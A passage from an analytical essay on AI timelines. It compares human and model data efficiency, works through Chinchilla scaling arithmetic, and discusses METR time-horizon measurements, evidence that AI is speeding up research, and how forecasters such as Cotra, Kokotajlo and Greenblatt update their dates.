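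His one concrete example was a small program he had just written for building a chatbot. Coding models had been little use to him because he had replaced a standard component with his own, and they kept trying to put the standard one back. He suspected that the models rely too much on what they have memorised and might do better with less knowledge. This fits the results with rare programming languages, but it was a single project a year ago, and he said the models were improving quickly.

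Patel, Sutskever and Karpathy all forecast AI that learns or works like a person. None of them gave a date for transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, and his definition could be met without such a system.

### Measuring the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people take in 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, 200 million words take 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets about 50,000 times as much data as that, and one trained on 100 trillion gets about 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold.

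Models need some of their extra data because they learn more subjects than a person does. No 18-year-old knows law, medicine and dozens of languages, so comparing total data makes models look less efficient than they are at any one subject. Patel's example of driving, a single skill, avoids part of this problem. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that even counting 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world, the teenager has used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. The companies need some of that data because their cars have to drive more safely than a new teenage driver.

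Counting only words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sight, sound and the other senses are included. If the human total is between 10 and 100 billion, the gap for models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens shrinks to between 100 and 10,000 times. Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so sensory data can't explain human intelligence. This is good evidence that people can become intelligent without sight or without hearing, but a blind child still hears and touches things, and a deaf child still sees, so both get far more than 200 million tokens of experience.

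Another objection is that evolution did our pre-training. The size of the genome limits how literally this can be true. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. That leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse, so DNA can't store the strength of each connection as a file of weights does. Patel concludes that evolution supplied a good way of learning and that people learn almost everything else in their own lifetimes.

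A small genome can still encode a great deal of skill. Karpathy pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for evolution that gives a model its starting point. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, and perhaps why they learn to drive so quickly. He thinks it explains much less about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved to do. His argument is strong, but mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging space and quantity.

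Patel's best reply is that models still need a lot of data after pre-training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student tries it once or twice. Evolution can't explain this difference, because by then both learners already have their general background. But the comparison is with learning that changes a model's weights. GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people without changing its weights.

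### Would bigger models need less data?

Larger models get more out of each token, so one might hope to close the gap by making them as large as the brain. Patel argues that even unlimited size would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. His figure comes from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to over 400 models. People usually call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the researchers built to test their findings:

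L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is uncertain. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited data.

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data:

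α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears, and the loss stays the same if the data term grows to take its place. The data term can therefore become 1 + β/α times as large, which means a developer can divide the amount of data by

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil (the forecaster from the 2023 debate) and colleagues checked the constants by reconstructing 240 of the original data points from a published chart. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and their own constants fit the data better. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another fit, which assumes the two exponents are equal.

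| Constants from | α | β | Most that unlimited parameters could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times less data |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times less |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times less |

Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly too high. Unlimited model size would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 7,000-fold, a factor of about seven. A model the size of the brain would reduce the gap less. Patel estimates that leading models have about five trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. With the 2024 constants, a twentyfold increase in size would cut the data needed about fourfold.

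These figures apply to models whose size and training data are balanced to make the best use of training compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a small model on far more data than that because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter. The 2024 constants imply that a model of unlimited size could match its loss with about 33 times less data. That saving is much bigger than Patel's, but the model would still use over 2,000 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads.

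The formula becomes unreliable at the extreme where Patel uses it. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. A model with unlimited parameters would have even fewer tokens per parameter, so ordinary training might save less data than the formula implies. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the training runs used to fit it.

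More importantly, the formula describes only one way of training, in which the model sees each token once. It has no term for better data or a better learning method. It also predicts loss, which measures how well a model predicts text on average, while forecasters care about how quickly it can learn a new job. A small drop in loss might come with a large improvement in learning from a prompt, as happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The calculation is good evidence that making existing models bigger won't give them human sample efficiency in pre-training, but it doesn't rule out a different method that would.

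### Experiments with less data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for such methods by fixing the data at 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a childhood, without limiting computation. They trained on the data repeatedly, applied a much stronger penalty against memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the best version of this method would match standard training on about five times as much data. That estimate extrapolates their results to models of unlimited size, and a fivefold saving is small compared with a gap of thousands of times. Still, the saving came from fairly simple changes, so ordinary methods were wasting some of the data.

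A new model design doesn't necessarily need less data. Diffusion language models fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that, for a given amount of computation, these models do best when they are correspondingly smaller and trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla formula prescribes.

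Researchers have also tried to make lessons from experience permanent. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and fine-tune itself on them. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passage alone, and 47.0% after fine-tuning on notes from a model trained to write useful ones. But as the model absorbed new passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. Such forgetting is a long-standing obstacle to continual learning, and a system that forgets old lessons as it learns new ones would not improve much with experience.

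Patel describes a promising alternative called on-policy self-distillation in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. By the end of a long session, a model's context contains material that helps it work well. Developers train a copy that lacks this material to make the same predictions, which moves the helpful information into the copy's weights. The copy gets a training signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one reward for the whole session. But the method can only pass on what the model learned in context.

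A model can also make up for scarce experience with extra computation. EfficientZero, the game-playing system that Cotra discussed in 2022, simulates dozens of moves for every one it makes. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human beginner if both had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. He suggests that future models might build simulations of a user's work and practise in them, though he acknowledges that an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

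Continual learning is already in use, but it relies on data from many users. Cursor, a programming tool, updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using feedback from over 400 million requests a day. That feedback covers only whether people accepted the suggestion. Patel knows of no product in which a model learns different things for different users. The reason is that a single user generates too little data for current methods.

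### How well people transfer what they learn

People are much better at learning quickly than at far transfer, which is applying a skill to a distant task. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, reviewed a century of disagreement about whether people can do this. They attributed much of the disagreement to researchers not specifying what made a task distant. They proposed describing what a person learned and how the setting had changed, including the subject, the place and the time that had passed.

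*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) examines whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory training improve general reasoning or schoolwork. The better-designed studies, which gave the comparison group another activity rather than nothing, found little or no benefit. This evidence suggests that knowing how to drive would not much help the woman in our earlier example learn to sail.

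The comparison between hunting antelope and running a company is misleading if it suggests that an individual carries one skill over to the other. A skilled hunter would probably be a poor executive at first, but the human brain can learn either job in a reasonable time. A forecaster who waits for an AI trained only on chess to do well in business is therefore setting a standard that people don't meet. A fairer standard is whether an AI can learn business from about as much experience as a person gets, and the data gap is directly relevant to that.

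The studies of chess and music compare people who already share years of talking, playing and going to school, and they measure what one extra activity adds. They can't measure how much the shared background helps everyone learn new things, which is closer to what pre-training does for a model.

### Whether the gap delays transformative AI

A model can be worth training even if it learns very inefficiently, as Patel himself points out. A person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth teaching, but a developer can train a model on that code once and then run it in billions of sessions.

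How much the gap matters depends on how many people do the job. Suppose a person learns a job in a year, and an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience. If watching other people work were as useful as practising, recording 3,000 workers for four months would provide it. That is a modest project for bookkeeping or customer service, but the data would take centuries to collect for a role that exists in only one company.

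Patel adds that developers need to be able to replay the task. A thousand copies of a model can each attempt the same programming problem in an identical copy of the software, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout page. He thinks this is one reason AI has learned to use ordinary websites more slowly than to code. Running an election campaign or building a company is even harder to replay, because each attempt takes years and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. Becoming good at such work therefore requires learning a lot from a little experience.

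In-context learning might fill part of the gap. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about three million tokens, only three times what current models can hold in context. Memory is a bigger problem. Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so three million tokens would take nearly a terabyte for each user, about seven times as much as the model itself. Newer designs need less memory, but including video of every working hour, at about a million tokens an hour, would raise the total to a billion tokens.

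A long context is also useful only if the model learns from what is in it. In Epoch AI's tests with Earthborne Rangers, the models had notes from earlier games and still didn't improve. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can learn from their context, though over minutes rather than months. Patel now imagines an early form of continual learning at the end of 2027, in which an AI works with someone for a week and then absorbs what it learned if the person approves. He gives no probability for this, and it falls well short of the human-like learning he had expected by 2032, so it isn't clear that his timeline has changed.

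The remaining reply is that AI could solve the problem itself by doing AI research. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, told Patel that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning. The co-author gave even odds that it would be solved by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because AI that codes better than any person would speed up the search for better algorithms. Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that the largest training runs will soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as much. If AI could learn as much as a human from the same amount of computation, a single run of that size could produce something vastly superhuman.

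*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, develops this reply in the most detail. Forethought agrees that trained networks transfer poorly, so a network trained on chess does badly at Go. But the same learning method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered both games. Similarly, if AI discovers a more efficient learning method while working on digital tasks, that method could apply to most other jobs. Forethought expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within about a year of such a discovery, if companies agree to share their data.

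That argument is plausible, but it assumes that AI can do the research while still learning inefficiently. Forethought argues that today's models understand current methods because people have written millions of pages about them, whereas nothing has been written about a method that an AI has just invented. The AI may therefore be worse than a human researcher at using its own discovery. AI could write the missing examples, but this would take time and computation. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the period of rapid progress more than twice as long.

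Forethought is less confident about the period before that. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next, and reinforcement learning on one kind of task still seems to help only a little with others. If that doesn't change, developers may have to build training material for most parts of a researcher's job, which Forethought accepts could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

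## Progress in coding and AI research through direct training

AI companies have used reinforcement learning most successfully in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Programming is therefore the best available test of Cotra's argument that a specialist AI could transform the world by speeding up AI research. In 2026 AI agents did months' worth of some kinds of programming with little help, and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But the agents were much worse at judging which research was worth doing, and nobody has shown that faster AI research would soon produce AI that can do most other jobs.

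### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon.

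Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On the curve through those two points, it would complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do anything a person does in five hours, or that it works for five hours itself.

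The table gives approximate 50% horizons from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and reported that ability was also becoming harder to measure.

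METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they have more recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computation, but they can't sustain that pace once it uses a large share.

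A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell in the easier range. Later gains came above that range, so they are stronger evidence of progress than gains of the same multiple within it.

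Another limit is the choice of tasks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a METR researcher, describes them as well-scoped, easy to score and suitable for someone with little background knowledge of the project. AI will be able to do a month of such work by the end of 2027 if the recent trend continues, or by the end of 2029 if progress follows the slower long-run trend. A month-long task of this kind is something like a new employee's first project, so completing one would be weak evidence that AI can do work that depends on years in the job.

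### Horizons on other kinds of work

METR compared AI time horizons across several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Software, competition mathematics and science questions all had horizons of roughly one to several hours, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

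Developers were training models directly for most of the fields METR compared, so ability could have grown similarly in several of them with little transfer, rather than because one general ability was improving. METR also had to estimate many of the human times from rough data. The comparison is better evidence that ability was uneven than of why it grew.

Differences within programming were also large. Some software tasks don't need new ideas and are easy and cheap for an AI to check, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that horizons on these tasks were about 20 times longer than on METR's set. He had expected them to be about four times longer. He put the horizon on such tasks, as of March 2026, somewhere between a month and several years.

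Greenblatt based this partly on his own experiments. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to prompt the agents to continue. The code was poor, and one program was probably worse than the best free alternative. Greenblatt did not identify the projects, so others can't check his estimates, but the estimates are consistent with other demonstrations he cites, including a C compiler written almost entirely by Claude.

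The agents succeeded largely because they could write tests and keep correcting their programs until the tests passed. A simple model shows how much this can lengthen a horizon. Suppose an agent has a chance m of making a serious mistake in each hour's worth of work, and it finds and repairs a share r of its mistakes. For small m, its 50% horizon is about

h = ln 2 / (m(1 − r))

If m is 5% and the agent repairs nothing, the horizon is 14 hours. If it repairs 19 mistakes out of 20, the horizon is 277 hours, or about seven working weeks. As r approaches one, the horizon grows without limit, even though the agent still makes mistakes at the same rate. For this reason, Greenblatt expects each doubling of the horizon to become easier once an agent can recover from most mistakes.

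Developers can also train a model more easily on tasks that are easy to check, but Greenblatt thinks it matters more that the AI can check its own work. He sees a much larger gap between tasks an AI can check itself and tasks only its developers can check than between tasks only developers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, the long horizons reflect how easily the AI can correct its mistakes as much as the skill it gained from direct training. They may not carry over to work whose results take months to appear, even if developers find a way to train on it.

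### Training on mathematics and code

Several controlled studies have tested whether reinforcement learning in one field helps in another. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared over 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. The researchers then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning often made the model worse at them.

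Transfer also depends on the field being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on six kinds of problem. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science with practice in other fields, but needed direct practice to improve substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The first three are common in pre-training data and the others are not, so reinforcement learning may have helped mainly by drawing out skills the models already had.

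If so, direct training should help less with the parts of research that people seldom write down, such as deciding which of ten plausible experiments to run. The studies can't show this directly, since they tested fairly small models on problems with definite answers. Greenblatt reports something similar from using much larger models. He finds that they have poor judgment in many fields, that their judgment improves more slowly than their other abilities, and that good judgment in one field doesn't transfer well to others.

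Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil expect much broader training to change this. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they compare reinforcement learning in 2025 to language models before GPT-3, and predict that training on thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

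They estimate that this would take roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks, measured by how long people would need to do them. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about six years' worth. To produce enough tasks, they suggest having models rebuild existing software, because the original program can be used to check the copy.

Raventós and colleagues' experiment with linear functions offers some support, but the models in Goddard and colleagues' experiment handled every task only after training had covered nearly the whole range. Ten thousand years of rebuilding software might therefore produce an excellent software engineer that still learns other jobs slowly. The founders also have a commercial interest in selling environments.

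Unlike Cotra, they expect direct training on enough specialities to produce quick learning. In 2023, Erdil gave weak transfer as an important reason for his long timeline, but he was now describing a way developers might overcome it.

### Evidence from AI companies

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. That month, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

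These two findings are compatible. Suppose AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The job would then take three quarters as long, so progress would be only a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly or make people much faster at the rest.

METR found more acceleration after studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. Its November report, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered this figure very uncertain.

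METR's estimate includes unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This may help explain why the estimate was higher than Anthropic's earlier ones. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

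Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Even accurate answers could be consistent with a doubling across the company, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

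Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In another estimate, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the average researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and Greenblatt's experience of poor code from agents is a reason to doubt that.

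OpenAI has published more detail about which tasks agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimated success rates on its own research tasks:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The October figures put the 50% horizon below four hours, far shorter than METR's tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted.

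Naam is right that real work is a better guide than a benchmark to whether AI can replace researchers. But success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. An AI can also greatly speed up research by doing short tasks well, so low time horizons on real work don't rule out the acceleration METR found.

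### Research that needs judgment

The specialist argument doesn't require AI to make great discoveries. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed it up considerably. Eventually, though, a shortage of good ideas or of computation for experiments would hold them back.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering for a project without producing acceptable research.

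METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A research problem can be hard even when its results are easy to score. In a public contest, volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. Each 1% gain made by people had cost an estimated $2,500. The contest maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could be used, though many weren't very original.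 Volunteers had probably found most of the easy improvements already, which makes this a harder test than ordinary research.

AI judgment may be improving quickly. A preliminary study by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgment on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, took the study as a reason to expect faster progress. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that judgment is a fixed barrier, but it comes from tasks with checkable answers, the kind on which AI does best.

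In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but that progress could accelerate further. This supports Cotra's claim that AI can speed up research without learning as people do, at least up to a doubling. It doesn't show how much further AI can go before people become the bottleneck.

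### How Greenblatt's dates moved

Greenblatt has published his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at several points.

| Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% |
| After GPT-5, in August 2025 | 15% |
| Early 2026 | 26% |

He lowered it in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) because large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced the jump he thought possible. At the time, he expected METR's horizons to double about every 170 days, but over 2025 as a whole they doubled roughly every three and a half months. Agents also did much better than he expected on large software tasks.

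The increase from 15% to 26% implies a likelihood ratio of about two. That seems reasonable, since he had predicted a fourfold gap between easily checked tasks and METR's set but found one of about twentyfold. A much larger change would be harder to justify because, as he points out, most AI research is not easy and cheap to check.

Greenblatt also forecasts parity, a milestone Cotra defined. A field reaches parity when it would be better off losing all its human workers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives the medians below for himself and for Cotra. His second milestone covers fighting wars as well as production.

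| Milestone | Cotra | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in industry and the production of AI | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |

The second milestone is closer to transformative AI because it includes manufacturing, construction and mining. Both forecasters expect it a few years after the first, which is consistent with Cotra's belief that automated research would soon lead to other abilities. But their dates are judgments, and no experiment has measured how long the gap between the milestones would be.

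### How AI Futures treats missing abilities

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company will have an "Automated Coder," meaning that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project's December 2025 model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length judged sufficient for this. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the resulting median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

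| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he reduced the 80% horizon he required from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

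The model has no separate date for solving continual learning. A forecaster who thinks continual learning is necessary can require a longer horizon, assuming that an AI couldn't complete a year-long project without learning from its first months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that no finite horizon may be enough. Kokotajlo's lower requirement therefore depends partly on his view that a coding specialist can manage without continual learning, and the horizon trend can't test that view.

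In its next update, the group added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programming. It gave most weight to the latter, known as uplift. If u is the speed of programming compared with working without AI, a simple version assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u is now 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. The time remaining is

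5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from summer 2026, this gives spring 2028. The result depends heavily on present uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, as roughly the lower bound for present uplift. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time would take 44 months, until about spring 2030.

Uplift partly reflects missing abilities, because an AI that learns slowly on the job already helps programmers less than it otherwise would. Extending the trend is reasonable if these weaknesses shrink as other abilities improve. If one persists, it may matter more as AI takes over the rest of the work, and uplift would then grow more slowly. The full model also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so it can't represent a permanent gap.

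The forecasters partly allow for this. Lifland moved his date later because of possible data shortages and mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The group's overall dates moved only slightly earlier in this update.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considered some reason for confidence. But the methods are not fully independent, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs themselves and all three use data from a period when programming was improving unusually fast. The group also estimates that events are moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

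### Results that would favour each view

The specialist view would gain support if Anthropic's research kept speeding up while its models still failed to improve with practice at unfamiliar tasks, as in Epoch AI's board game test. If models became much better learners at the same time, faster research would no longer show that specialists are enough. It would also help if independent researchers accepted results like those that authors rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Agents would also need to succeed without someone repeatedly correcting their choices. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still needed at least one human intervention.

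If scores on checkable programming tasks kept rising while research stopped accelerating, weak transfer would look like the main obstacle. Shortages of computation or ideas could produce the same pattern, so researchers would need a more direct test. They could give agents two methods of similar difficulty, one widely discussed in their training data and one invented after training, with comparable documentation for both. If agents did well with the familiar method but could use the new one only after retraining, they would struggle with research that kept producing new methods.

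Even a successful automated researcher would not test Cotra's last step. The best evidence for that step would be a training method, developed by AI, that let models learn several jobs outside software with much less data than before. If developers instead had to build new training environments for each job, AI research might become very fast while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

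## How much a demonstration should change a forecast

A forecaster may know which results would support her view without knowing how much each should change her forecast. In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave numbers for how much each stage of an imagined future would change theirs. Cotra and Erdil have since changed their dates, though not because of the results they had named.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

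A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To update on a result, a forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio:

Odds after = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2032. She thinks a certain demonstration is 60% likely within a year if transformative AI will arrive by then, and 20% likely if it won't. The demonstration is three times as likely in the first case, so seeing it raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.75, or a probability of about 43%.

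The same ratio would move one person from 50% to 75% and another from 6% to only 16%. All three people could agree on the strength of the evidence, so percentage points are a poor measure of it.

If the demonstration doesn't happen, the ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or a half, and her probability falls to 11%. She gives the demonstration a 28% chance overall, so the weighted average of 43% and 11% is 20%, where she started. Any consistent set of probabilities has this property. If she expected her forecast to be higher on average after the test, she should already have raised it.

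### Kokotajlo's six stages

Kokotajlo often writes scenarios to find out where people disagree. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explains that people talk past each other when they use abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff", and that comparing concrete stories can clear up the confusion. In the 2023 debate he sketched six stages:

1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can read a screen and produce keystrokes and mouse clicks.
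2. Third quarter of 2024: its developers fine-tune it into a general assistant that works on tasks in the background.
3. Early 2025: a larger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try.
4. Third quarter of 2025: a newer model steadily learns more tasks from a huge base of customers. Researchers at AI companies reportedly become about twice as productive.
5. Early 2026: the next version does basically all the work at the company that made it, while people watch and make suggestions.
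6. Third quarter of 2026: superintelligent AGI arrives.

He then asked each debater what probability they would give to AGI by 2027 at each stage. The table shows their answers from *AI Timelines*, with each step's implied likelihood ratio in brackets.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% (1.0) | 28% (1.6) | 6% (1.0) |
| 2 | 65% (1.9) | 37% (1.5) | 12% (2.1) |
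| 3 | 70% (1.3) | 50% (1.7) | 15% (1.3) |
| 4 | 90% (3.9) | 75% (3.0) | 30% (2.4) |
| 5 | 95% (2.1) | 87% (2.2) | 95% (44) |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

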